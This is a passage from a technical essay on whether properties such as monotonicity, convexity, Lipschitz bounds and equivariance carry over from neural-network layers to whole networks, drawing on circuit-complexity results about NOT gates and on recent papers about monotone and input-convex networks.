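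Every valid one-hot code has the same number of ones, so Fischer's construction works here unchanged, and a monotone function of the code can match any function of the options. Language models receive each word or piece of a word in a form equivalent to a one-hot code over the vocabulary, so requiring such a model to be monotone in those inputs would not exclude any function of the text.

When numbers are written in binary, a function can be monotone in the digits but not in the number itself. For example, the last digit of a whole number is a monotone function of the digits, since it is a copy of one of them, but it alternates between 0 and 1 as the number goes up.

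Other codes preserve the order. If the lender's network instead receives "income is at least middle" and "income is at least high", then low, middle and high incomes become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An increase in income then never lowers an input, so a network with non-negative weights can't lower the score.

### Softmax and normalisation

Many networks also contain operations that act on a whole layer at once. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by replacing each number z with eᶻ and dividing by the total. Raising one entry therefore lowers every other entry's share. Two linear units with non-negative weights and biases can produce the list (10x, 5). Softmax then gives the second entry a share of 0.993 when x is 0 and 0.007 when x is 1, which closely approximates NOT x.

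Subtracting a layer's mean from each entry can produce an exact NOT. The list (2x, 0) has mean x, so the subtraction turns it into (x, −x), and a unit that gives the second entry weight 1 and adds a bias of 1 outputs 1 − x. Layer normalisation, a common operation in transformers, begins with this subtraction. Some versions only divide by the overall size of the entries, but this also shrinks the positive entries when another one grows.

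Transformers use softmax in every attention layer, where it sets how much each position draws on the others. Making all of a transformer's weights non-negative would therefore not make it monotone. A constraint on components has to cover operations like softmax as well as the units.

### How few NOT gates are enough

A network needs far less negation than a complement for every input provides. A. A. Markov proved, in a theorem published in Russian in 1957 and in English in 1958, that a circuit with unlimited AND and OR gates can compute any function of n bits with ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 1,000, 10 NOT gates are enough to compute any number of functions at once. Fischer notes that a single function with one output needs at most 9.

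Markov also found exactly how many NOT gates each function needs. *Some Extensions of the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Kochergin and Mikhailovich, 2015) gives his result as ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉, where d is the largest number of times the output can fall from 1 to 0 as inputs switch step by step from 0 to 1, starting from any setting. A monotone function's output never falls, so it needs no NOT gates. XOR of two inputs can fall once and needs one, as in (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). XOR of 1,000 inputs can fall 500 times and needs 9.

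Fischer's construction shows how so few gates can negate so many inputs. With three inputs, two NOT gates are enough:

1. Sort the inputs so that the ones come first. This needs no negation, because the larger of two bits is their OR and the smaller is their AND. Call the sorted bits t₁, t₂ and t₃. Then t₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1, t₂ if at least two are, and t₃ if all three are.
2. Negate t₂ with the first NOT gate. If t₂ is 0, then t₃ must be 0 too, and only t₁ is still in doubt. If t₂ is 1, then t₁ must be 1, and only t₃ is in doubt. The formula u = (t₁ AND NOT t₂) OR t₃ picks out whichever bit is in doubt.
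3. Negate u with the second NOT gate. Now NOT t₁ is (NOT t₂) AND (NOT u), and NOT t₃ is (NOT t₂) OR (NOT u).
4. Recover NOT x for each original input x. The input x is 0 exactly when leaving it out doesn't change the number of ones. So for each k from 1 to 3, check that either NOT tₖ is 1 or at least k of the other inputs are 1, and take the AND of the three results.

With a longer list, each NOT gate determines half of the bits that are still unknown, so 10 gates are enough for up to 1,023 inputs. Fischer left some details to the reader, and the blog post *Details Left To The Reader…* (2014) fills them in.

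In the example, t₂ and u are the two binary digits of the number of ones among the inputs. This is an instance of a general result. Sung and Tanaka, in *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Inverters*, cite a proof that when n + 1 is a power of two, every circuit that negates all n inputs with the fewest possible NOT gates applies them to the binary digits of this count. This helps explain why one negative weight at the output of a network could do so much, since it subtracts the whole count at once, while a NOT gate can reverse only one digit.

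Using so few NOT gates doesn't make a circuit much larger. A circuit with n inputs and C gates becomes one with at most 2C gates plus a number that grows like n²(log n)². *Improved construction of negation-limited circuits* (Beals, 1995) reduced the number of added gates to one that grows like n log n. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction from about 100 million gates to about 10,000. *Negation-Limited Inverters of Linear Size* (Morizumi and Suzuki, 2010) reduced it to a constant multiple of n by using slightly more NOT gates than the minimum.

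Using fewer NOT gates than the limit can require a much larger circuit, even for functions that can be computed with fewer. Sung and Tanaka, in *Lower bounds of the negation-limited circuit complexity*, describe a circuit of moderate size with log₂(n + 1) NOT gates whose size must grow exponentially if it uses even one fewer. The savings also depend on depth, since each NOT gate in Fischer's construction needs the result of the one before. *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas* (2008) reports that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates are not always enough in circuits of constant depth.

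Allowing a network "only a few" negations is therefore a weak restriction if the network can be deep, and weaker still if some errors are acceptable. Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2014), in *Learning circuits with few negations*, show that about half as many NOT gates as exact computation needs, plus a constant, are enough to match any function on 99% of its inputs. But the number of examples needed to learn a function is exponential, and each additional NOT gate in its circuit roughly doubles the exponent, as long as there are few NOT gates compared with log n.

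### Which inputs the guarantee is about

A monotonicity guarantee applies to the particular inputs a network receives, when one rises and the others stay the same. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the example of a recommender system that should prefer the product with more reviews if two products are otherwise identical. Kitouni and colleagues warn that it makes no sense to require the output to rise with two inputs if one is always the negative of the other.

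Ordinary data contain milder versions of this. Suppose a network's estimate of a house's price can never fall when the floor area or the garden gets larger. An extension built on the garden increases the floor area but shrinks the garden, so the estimate can still fall. The guarantee covers a change in floor area alone, so the owner can't use it to predict whether the extension would lower the estimate.

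We can check whether a guarantee extends to a real-world quantity by treating the encoding as an extra first layer of the network. If increasing the quantity never lowers any encoded input, the two-line proof covers this layer too, and the output can't fall. If increasing it lowers any input, non-negative weights alone can't rule out a fall in the output.

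## Which properties of the parts carry over to the whole network?

Five useful properties carry over from the layers of an ordinary network to the whole network. Each proof takes only a few lines but requires a condition on how the layers fit together.

| Property | Meaning | The network has it if | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The output is Wx + b for some matrix W and constant b | no layer has an activation function | How much does each input contribute? |
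| Monotone | Raising an input never lowers the output | every unit and every operation between layers is monotone | Can raising this input lower the output? |
| Convex | A straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it | every layer is convex, and every layer after the first is also non-decreasing | What is the lowest possible output? |
| L-Lipschitz | Moving the input by d moves the output by at most Ld | the layers' constants multiply to at most L | How far can the input safely move? |
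| Equivariant | Transforming the input transforms the output in the same way | every layer respects the same group of transformations | What happens if we shift or reorder the input? |

### Linear, monotone and convex layers

As we have seen, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, and a network of monotone units is monotone. In a linear network, each entry of the combined weight matrix gives the effect of one input on one output, regardless of the other inputs.

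A composition of convex functions is not always convex, but it is when the outer function is also non-decreasing. Suppose f and g are convex, g is non-decreasing, and m is the midpoint between x and y. Because f is convex, f(m) is at most the average of f(x) and f(y). Because g is non-decreasing, g(f(m)) is at most g of that average, which is at most the average of g(f(x)) and g(f(y)) because g is convex. The same argument works with weighted averages for every other point between x and y, so the composition is convex.

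If g can decrease, the proof fails. For example, |x| − 1 and |y| are both convex, but feeding the first into the second gives ||x| − 1|, which is W-shaped and not convex. It is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but rises to 1 between them. In a ReLU network, the first layer can have weights of either sign, since nothing comes before it, but later layers need non-negative weights for the proof to apply.

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest output. This property doesn't help find the highest output, which could occur at any corner of the region of allowed inputs.

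### Lipschitz constants multiply

Suppose a layer with Lipschitz constant L₁ feeds into a layer with constant L₂. If the input moves by a distance d, the first layer's output moves by at most L₁d and the second layer's by at most L₂L₁d, so the two layers together have a constant of at most L₂L₁. ReLU has a constant of 1. With ordinary straight-line distance, the constant of a linear layer is the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

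These constants are for whole layers, and a layer's constant can be larger than those of its units. A unit that copies its input has a constant of 1, but if 100 units all copy the same input, raising that input by 1 moves the layer's output by √100 = 10.

Lipschitz bounds are useful for classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If the list of scores moves by a distance D, the margin shrinks by at most √2 D, which happens when the top score falls by D/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the network has Lipschitz bound L, an input change smaller than margin/(√2 L) therefore cannot change the chosen class. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used this rule to certify networks, and applying it takes only one run of the network.

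The margin rule gives a distance within which no change can flip the output. This avoids the hard search for the smallest change that flips it, but the distance may be much smaller than that change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule certifies only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

Lipschitz constants multiply across layers, so constants slightly above 1 can give a deep network a large bound. If each of 100 layers has a constant of 1.1, the bound for the whole network is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a margin of 1 certifies a radius of only about 0.00005. If every layer has a constant of 1, the same margin certifies a radius of 0.71, so most designs hold each layer's constant to 1. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the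 photograph by about 0.07 was enough to eliminate that margin. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

The certificate is valid only if the layer constants are true upper bounds. A common algorithm for estimating a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

### When the product is too pessimistic

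The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far above the network's true constant, which is NP-hard to compute. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). Each layer has a constant of 1,000, so the product is a million. The inner ReLU is never negative, so multiplying it by −1000 never gives a positive number. The output is therefore always 0, and the true constant is 0. The paper also cites earlier measurements in which the product was too high by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

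The product also depends on how we scale each unit's weights. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the function, but it can greatly increase the product. Other rescalings can reduce it. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by rescaling alone. A more sophisticated method reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

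Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, because they multiply parts of the input together and the slope of such a product grows without limit as the input grows. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention so that it has one, and limited the norm of every weight matrix. Their 145-million-parameter transformer, with a Lipschitz bound of 10, reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. But the model stayed far from this worst case in practice. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

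### What Lipschitz limits cost

Holding every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 can exclude functions that are 1-Lipschitz. The standard example is |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The hidden weights (1, −1) and the output weights (1, 1) each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2.

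Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that no ReLU network of any size can represent |x| if all its layers have norm at most 1. By the chain rule, the network's slope is the product of its layers' derivatives, and no layer can increase the slope's size. Since |x| has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at 0, every layer must preserve that size. A ReLU layer does so only where every unit that affects the output is on. If this is true almost everywhere, the ReLUs never change anything that affects the output, so the network is linear and cannot represent |x|.

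ReLU networks learn |x| reasonably well when the Lipschitz constant of each layer is not limited, so the obstacle is that limit. *ExLipBaB* (2026) trained networks without the limit from 20 random starting points. Most had a true Lipschitz constant very close to 1, but multiplying the layer constants together gave an estimate that was almost three times too high on average.

Anil and colleagues solve the problem with an activation function called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never shrinks the slope. To compute |x| with groups of two:

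1. The first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2). Its weights have norm 1.
2. Sorting puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output weights, (1/√2, −1/√2), also have norm 1 and give |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Three-layer ReLU networks scored 0.51 in a test on cone-shaped functions of 128 inputs, where a perfect fit scores 1. Networks that sorted pairs scored 0.87, and networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00.

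GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof limits the weights of each unit, whose absolute values must add up to at most 1 after the first layer. Sorting two values gives their maximum and minimum, so if two networks obey the limits, a third that also obeys them can compute the maximum or minimum of their outputs. Combining functions that each match the target at two points then gives an approximation as close as we like. Anil and colleagues left open whether this also works when the limit is on each matrix's norm.

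Without sorting, the limit on single units greatly reduces the robustness a network can certify, even for AND. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measures distance by the largest change in any one input. A unit that weights d inputs equally can then give each a weight of at most 1/d, so flipping one input barely affects its total. The paper proves that for an AND of d inputs, there are examples on which no such network, whatever its size, can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although some 1-Lipschitz function certifies 1/2. With 100 inputs, the two radii are 0.005 and 0.5. These networks therefore can't compute AND robustly, even though a single threshold unit can compute it. Sorting pairs of values helps, but some functions then need a depth proportional to d.

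More recent work shows that ReLU can do better with different wiring or a more careful bound. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses layers that subtract a term from their input. A layer computes x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if τ is between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's norm. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. With suitably limited linear layers in between, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region, using only three more units per layer than there are inputs. Some of the linear layers have constants above 1 even though the whole network doesn't, so holding every layer to 1 is sufficient but not necessary.

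A classifier has one output per class. Brau and colleagues describe the general case of several outputs as unsolved, although Anil and colleagues had an answer for the case where distance is measured by the largest change in any one number.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, keep ordinary ReLU layers but calculate the Lipschitz bound differently. Their bound doesn't count ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together, because the two can't both be active. This lowers the bound for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from 2 to 1, its true Lipschitz constant. With this kind of bound held fixed, deep ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy. At least part of ReLU's apparent weakness therefore came from how people calculated the bound.

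### Equivariant layers and the inputs they confuse

A network is equivariant if all its layers are equivariant to the same group of transformations, such as shifts of an image or reorderings of a list. In a group, combining any two transformations or undoing any one gives a transformation that is also in the group. A layer f is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in the group, where gx is the transformed version of x. For two equivariant layers, f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)), so their composition is equivariant. This requires g to act on the output of f₁ in the same way as on the input of f₂. If one layer is equivariant to every reordering of a list and the next only to shifts, the proof covers only shifts.

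A symmetry requirement can be very strict. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear layers that turn one list of n numbers into another so that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. Such a layer can only multiply each number by a, add b times the sum of the list, and add a constant c. It has three adjustable numbers, while an ordinary layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,100. In return, once we know the network's output for one ordering of a list, we know it for all the others.

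Equivariant layers can also fail to distinguish inputs that need different answers. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a message-passing network, every node repeatedly applies the same rule to update its value from its own value and its neighbours' values. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Every node in either graph has two neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same value, they will therefore still share a value after each layer, and the network cannot tell the two graphs apart however many layers it has.

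For the same reason, these networks can't count triangles. They also can't distinguish some chemically different molecules, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

As with monotonicity, extra inputs can remove the restriction. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including giving each node its own identifier. Counting the triangles at each edge in advance also works. Another approach is to compute with groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, but this needs memory that grows like nᵏ for n nodes.

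Pacini and colleagues show that some networks with one hidden layer can distinguish any two lists that aren't reorderings of each other, yet can't approximate every continuous function that ignores order. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding ordinary fully connected layers at the end removes this limitation when the output ignores order. Depth can therefore expand what an equivariant network can approximate, whereas an ordinary network needs only one hidden layer to approximate any continuous function.

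### Properties that don't carry over

Several natural ways to keep a unit simple put a limit on some number, but that number can multiply from layer to layer:

- **Inputs read.** If each unit reads two values, a unit in the 20th layer can depend on 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) sketches a proof that any function a program can compute quickly breaks down into a manageable number of parts that each read only a few values.
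- **Linear pieces.** Let T(x) be 2x for x from 0 to 1/2 and 2(1 − x) for x from 1/2 to 1. Its graph is a single tooth made of two straight pieces. Applying T ten times in a row gives 512 teeth and 1,024 pieces. As Shi and colleagues explain, a standard way to approximate x² is to subtract scaled-down copies of these sawtooth functions from x. With ten of them, the error is less than 0.0000003.
- **Degree.** The polynomial x² has degree 2, but squaring ten times in a row gives x¹⁰²⁴.

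Lipschitz constants multiply in the same way. In all four cases, a limit of 1 does carry over, because 1 × 1 = 1. If every unit reads only one value, the output depends on at most one input, and if every unit has only one linear piece or a degree of at most 1, the network is linear. A Lipschitz limit of 1 is much less restrictive. With the right activation function or wiring, a network can satisfy it and still approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

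## How much do monotone and convex networks give up?

Non-negative weights guarantee that a ReLU network is monotone, but they also make it convex. This rules out the many monotone functions that aren't convex, such as the square root, which always rises but more and more slowly.

### What non-negative ReLU networks miss

Mikulincer and Reichman show that a ReLU network with non-negative weights must differ from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. Such a network computes a convex function N. Suppose N stays within c of √x on this interval. Then N(0) ≤ c and N(1) ≤ 1 + c, so convexity gives N(1/4) ≤ ¾c + ¼(1 + c) = ¼ + c. But √¼ = ½, so N(1/4) must also be at least ½ − c. Both bounds can hold only if c is at least 1/8. The line x + 1/8 has a maximum error of exactly 1/8, so no network of this kind, however large, approximates √x on this interval better than a single linear unit.

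*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks can't approximate the maximum of two numbers either, even though it is both monotone and convex. The usual formula, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), has a negative weight, and the theorem implies that every ReLU formula for the maximum needs one.

The proof relies on how the network's slopes change as its inputs rise. If no weight is negative, raising the inputs can switch a ReLU unit on but never off. The network's slope in x is a sum over the paths from x to the output whose units are all on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. These products are never negative, so switching on more units can't reduce the slope. Raising any input therefore never lowers the slope in any input, a property Bakaev and colleagues call an isotonic gradient. The maximum doesn't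 have this property. At x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, the maximum is x, so its slope in x is 1. If we raise the inputs to x = 0.6 and y = 0.9, the maximum is y, and the slope in x falls to 0.

This rules out an exact match, and Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the unit square stays above 1/2048 however large the network is. Comparing the corners of the square gives a larger lower bound for the worst error. Because of the isotonic gradient, raising x from 0 to 1 must raise the network's output at least as much when y is 1 as when y is 0. But the maximum rises by 1 when y is 0 and doesn't change when y is 1. The errors at the four corners must therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/4. Once again, a linear function, (x + y)/2 + 1/4, does as well as any network.

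When the inputs are 0 or 1, the maximum is OR. So ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't output OR at any size, although a single unit can compute AND, and adding a threshold at the output would make OR possible. More generally, the inputs to such a network can reinforce one another but can't substitute for one another. In a model of house prices, for example, being next to a park could never reduce the amount a garden adds to the price.

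Changing the activation function from ReLU to maxout removes this second restriction. A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums, so it can compute a maximum directly. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) notes that maxout networks with non-negative weights can compute every function that is monotone, convex and made of finitely many linear pieces. In ordinary networks, the choice between ReLU and maxout hardly matters because a few ReLU units can replace a maxout unit. But that replacement uses subtraction, which non-negative weights don't allow.

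Nobody has yet fully described what non-negative ReLU networks can compute. With three or more inputs, a function can be monotone and convex with an isotonic gradient, yet no such network computes it exactly. Bakaev and colleagues give the example max(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), x + y + z).

### Getting all the monotone functions back

Threshold units aren't convex, and a network of them with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function. Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses three hidden layers and starts from a list of points where the function's value is known, sorted by that value from lowest to highest.

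1. For each point and each input, a unit in the first layer checks whether the input is at least as large as it is at that point.
2. For each point, an AND unit in the second layer is on if all of that point's checks succeed.
3. For each point, an OR unit in the third layer is on if the AND unit for that point, or for any point later in the list, is on.
4. The output adds up the OR units. The weight of each is the difference between its point's value and the previous one.

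For three points with values 1, 3 and 4, the output weights are 1, 2 and 1. If a new input is at least as large as the second point in every coordinate but smaller than the third in at least one, the first two OR units are on and the output is 1 + 2 = 3.

The extra depth is necessary. An ordinary threshold network can approximate any continuous function with one hidden layer, but a monotone one can fail to fit even four points. In an example adapted from Mikulincer and Reichman, the output should be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) must switch on hidden units whose output weights total 1. At least half of each such unit's input weight is on one of the two inputs, so doubling that input and setting the other to 0 keeps the unit on. The outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't both be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman leave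 open whether two hidden layers are enough.

The construction places its points on a grid. To approximate a function of d inputs with Lipschitz constant L to within an error e, it uses (d + 2)(L√d/e)ᵈ units. With L = 1 and e = 0.1, it uses 800 units for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. The construction, like the normal forms for Boolean functions, is closer to a lookup table than to a practical design.

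Monotonicity itself accounts for part of this extra size. Suppose 10,000 points lie in a row, each larger than the last in every coordinate, and each has a different value. In a monotone threshold network, moving from one point to the next must switch on at least one new unit in the first layer, and no unit switches off, so that layer needs at least 9,999 units. In an ordinary threshold network, units can switch on and off repeatedly, and the number needed grows only like the square root of the number of points, provided the points aren't too close together.

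Threshold units are also hard to train, because their output is flat almost everywhere and so gives training no slope to follow. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU can do the same job if the flat side alternates. ReLU is flat on the left. Its point reflection, −ReLU(−x), is the smaller of x and 0, so it is flat on the right. Feeding one into the other produces a ramp that is flat on both sides:

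ReLU(1 − ReLU(½ − ax))

This function is 0 up to x = −1/(2a), rises to 1 at x = 1/(2a) and stays there. For large a, it is almost a threshold unit. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function using three hidden layers that alternate between ReLU and its reflection.

The formula for the ramp also shows how to do this with ordinary ReLU units. Both of its weights, −a and −1, are negative. Their signs cancel, so the output still rises with x, but they reflect the ReLU between them. A ReLU network with an even number of weight layers, in which every weight is zero or negative, is therefore monotone, and Sartor and colleagues prove that four such layers can approximate every monotone function. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's formula for OR, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)), has this form. So banning positive weights limits a ReLU network much less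 than banning negative ones, even though both rules make the network monotone.

Networks with only non-positive weights can be hard to start training because whole layers may be inactive at first. Sartor and colleagues therefore built a version in which weights can have either sign, and the sign determines which reflection of the activation function applies. On five standard data sets, it matched or beat eight earlier methods. It predicted heart disease correctly 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the next best method. But a simple network with non-negative weights and S-shaped activation functions was only 0.2 percentage points behind in predicting loan defaults. These tests also required monotonicity in only some of the inputs, such as 2 of 13 for heart disease, so they don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if it had to be monotone in every input.

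*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead adds maximum and minimum operations around smaller monotone networks, which also makes it possible to express every sufficiently smooth monotone function.

### Monotone functions that need enormous monotone networks

A monotone network may need far more units than an ordinary network to compute the same function. The classic example is matching n workers to n jobs. The inputs record which workers can do which jobs, and the output is 1 if every worker can be given a different job that they can do. Teaching a worker another job never changes the output from 1 to 0, so the function is monotone. Circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it using a number of gates that grows as a power of n. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that with only AND and OR gates, the number grows faster than any power of n.

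*Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) improved this to an exponential bound, roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. The bound is weak for small cases. Taken literally, it gives only about 1,000 gates for 1,000 workers, but about 10³⁰ for a million.

Another of their examples helps explain why negation is useful for computing a monotone function. The function is true if every connected group of nodes in a graph has an even number of members. Adding an edge can't make it false, because merging two even groups gives another even group. The obvious way to compute it is to find each group and check whether its size is even. But the size of a single group can switch between even and odd many times as we add edges, so this intermediate result isn't monotone, even though the final answer is. Cavalar and colleagues prove that circuits with only AND and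 OR gates, where every intermediate result must be monotone, need exponential size to compute this function.

Éva Tardos had found the first exponential gap in 1988, with a more complicated function of a graph. Its value is at least the size of the largest set of nodes that are all joined to one another, and at most the number of colours needed to colour the nodes so that joined nodes differ. Mikulincer and Reichman use this function to prove an exponential gap for neural networks. They first extend it to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability that an edge is present and taking the function's average value. An ordinary threshold network can approximate the extended function to any fixed accuracy with a number of units that grows as a power of the number of inputs, but a monotone threshold network needs exponentially many units even to keep the error below 1/2.

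The proof turns networks back into circuits. If the error is below 1/2, rounding the output gives the exact value on inputs that are all 0 or 1. A moderately sized circuit of AND and OR gates can replace each monotone threshold unit. A small monotone network would therefore give a small circuit without NOT gates, which Tardos's theorem rules out.

Very little negation is enough to close these gaps. With 30 workers and 30 jobs, the matching function has 900 inputs, so Fischer's construction needs only 10 NOT gates and doesn't make the circuit much larger. Supplying each input's complement along with the input would also work.

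### The price of convexity

An input-convex network may have negative weights only on connections directly from the inputs, and these connections can lead to any layer. Unlike non-negative ReLU networks, input-convex ReLU networks can therefore compute every convex function made of finitely many linear pieces, including the maximum of any number of inputs.

They do this by keeping a running maximum. For three inputs, the first unit computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so h₁ + x₂ is the larger of x₁ and x₂. The second unit computes h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + x₂ − x₃), and the output is h₂ + x₃. The only negative weights are on inputs. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses the same method to compute the maximum of m linear functions with m − 1 hidden layers of one unit each.

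An ordinary network can instead run a knockout tournament, which halves the number of candidates in each round. Input-convex networks can't do this with ReLU units, because comparing two earlier winners means subtracting one hidden value from another. Bakaev and colleagues prove that these networks need exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. For 1,000 numbers, that is 999 layers, compared with 10 for a tournament and 2 for the best known construction for ordinary ReLU networks.

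The proof translates functions into shapes. A function that is the maximum of several linear pieces becomes a shape whose corners are the slopes of those pieces. Adding functions adds their shapes, and applying ReLU adds at most one corner. The maximum of three numbers gives a triangle, the maximum of four gives a tetrahedron, and so on. These shapes can only be written as sums of scaled copies of themselves, so addition doesn't help to build them. For the maximum of n numbers, the network therefore has to start from a single corner and add the other n − 1 one layer at a time.

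For every k, Bakaev and colleagues find a convex function of just three inputs that an ordinary ReLU network can compute with two hidden layers, but that no input-convex network can compute with k hidden layers. These depth bounds are for exact computation, so a shallower input-convex network might still approximate the function closely.

Input-convex networks can also need many more units, for the same reason that their lowest output is easy to find. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) considers networks in which each unit returns the larger of two weighted sums. It shows that an input-convex network of this kind with s units can be translated into a linear program with 2s inequalities. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Fast algorithms can solve linear programs, but the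 translation also means that a small input-convex network can't compute anything that requires a huge one. One example is the total value of the best way to divide n people into pairs, when each possible pair has its own value. A fast algorithm can compute this, but every linear program for it has exponentially many inequalities, so every input-convex network for it has exponentially many units.

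That result didn't prove a gap, because nobody knows whether ordinary networks can solve the pairing problem with fewer units. Hertrich and Stargalla proved the first exponential gap with a different problem. The inputs are the values of the one-way links between n nodes, and the output is the total value of the best tree of links that connects every node to a fixed root. The number of units an ordinary network needs grows no faster than n³, while an input-convex network needs exponentially many. They leave open whether this example is unusual or many functions behave the same way.

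### One subtraction restores everything

Hertrich and Loho prove that every maxout network is the difference between two monotone maxout networks, each with as many units as the original. The proof moves the subtractions towards the output, one unit at a time, using the identity

max(a − b, c − d) = max(a + d, b + c) − (b + d)

The terms inside the maximum on the right have only plus signs. The subtraction now comes after the unit, and later units can pass it on in the same way until a single subtraction is left at the output. The two networks may have more connections than the original, but not more units.

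Bakaev and colleagues point out that subtracting one monotone ReLU network from another can't produce every function an ordinary ReLU network can compute. The graph of max(x, y) has a crease along the line x = y, and no monotone ReLU network can have a crease in that direction, so the difference of two can't either. Input-convex ReLU networks can have creases in any direction, and their differences cover everything an ordinary ReLU network can compute. For example, the W-shaped function ||x| − 1| from the previous section equals 2max(|x|, 1) − (|x| + 1), a difference of two convex functions.

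Park and Kim subtract a fixed multiple of x² from a convex network, instead of subtracting a second network. This works for any function whose downward curvature has a known limit, but it gives up the main advantage of convexity. For example, x⁴ + x/10 is convex, but subtracting x² leaves two valleys of different depths, so an algorithm that only moves downhill can end up in the shallower one.

The difference of two monotone networks still gives quick bounds on the output, as mixed monotonicity does, but the bounds can be loose. For example, if x and y are between 0 and 1, writing |x − y| as 2max(x, y) − (x + y) gives bounds of −2 and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1.

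## Can linear, bilinear or one-variable parts still add up to any function?

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, but only if the arithmetic is exact and nothing else happens between the layers. Bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of weighted sums, can approximate any continuous function if there are enough of them. Functions of one variable, combined only by addition, can represent every continuous function exactly.

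### Why linear layers collapse

Suppose one layer computes W₁x + b₁, and the next multiplies the result by W₂ and adds b₂. The output is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Two linear layers in sequence are equivalent to one linear layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂, and repeating this step reduces any number of linear layers to one. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make no difference, because x + Wx is also linear in x.

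The proof assumes that only linear layers act on the signal and that multiplying out the brackets doesn't change the result. Most modern networks break the first assumption by normalising their layers, and rounding in computer arithmetic breaks the second.

### Normalisation as an activation function

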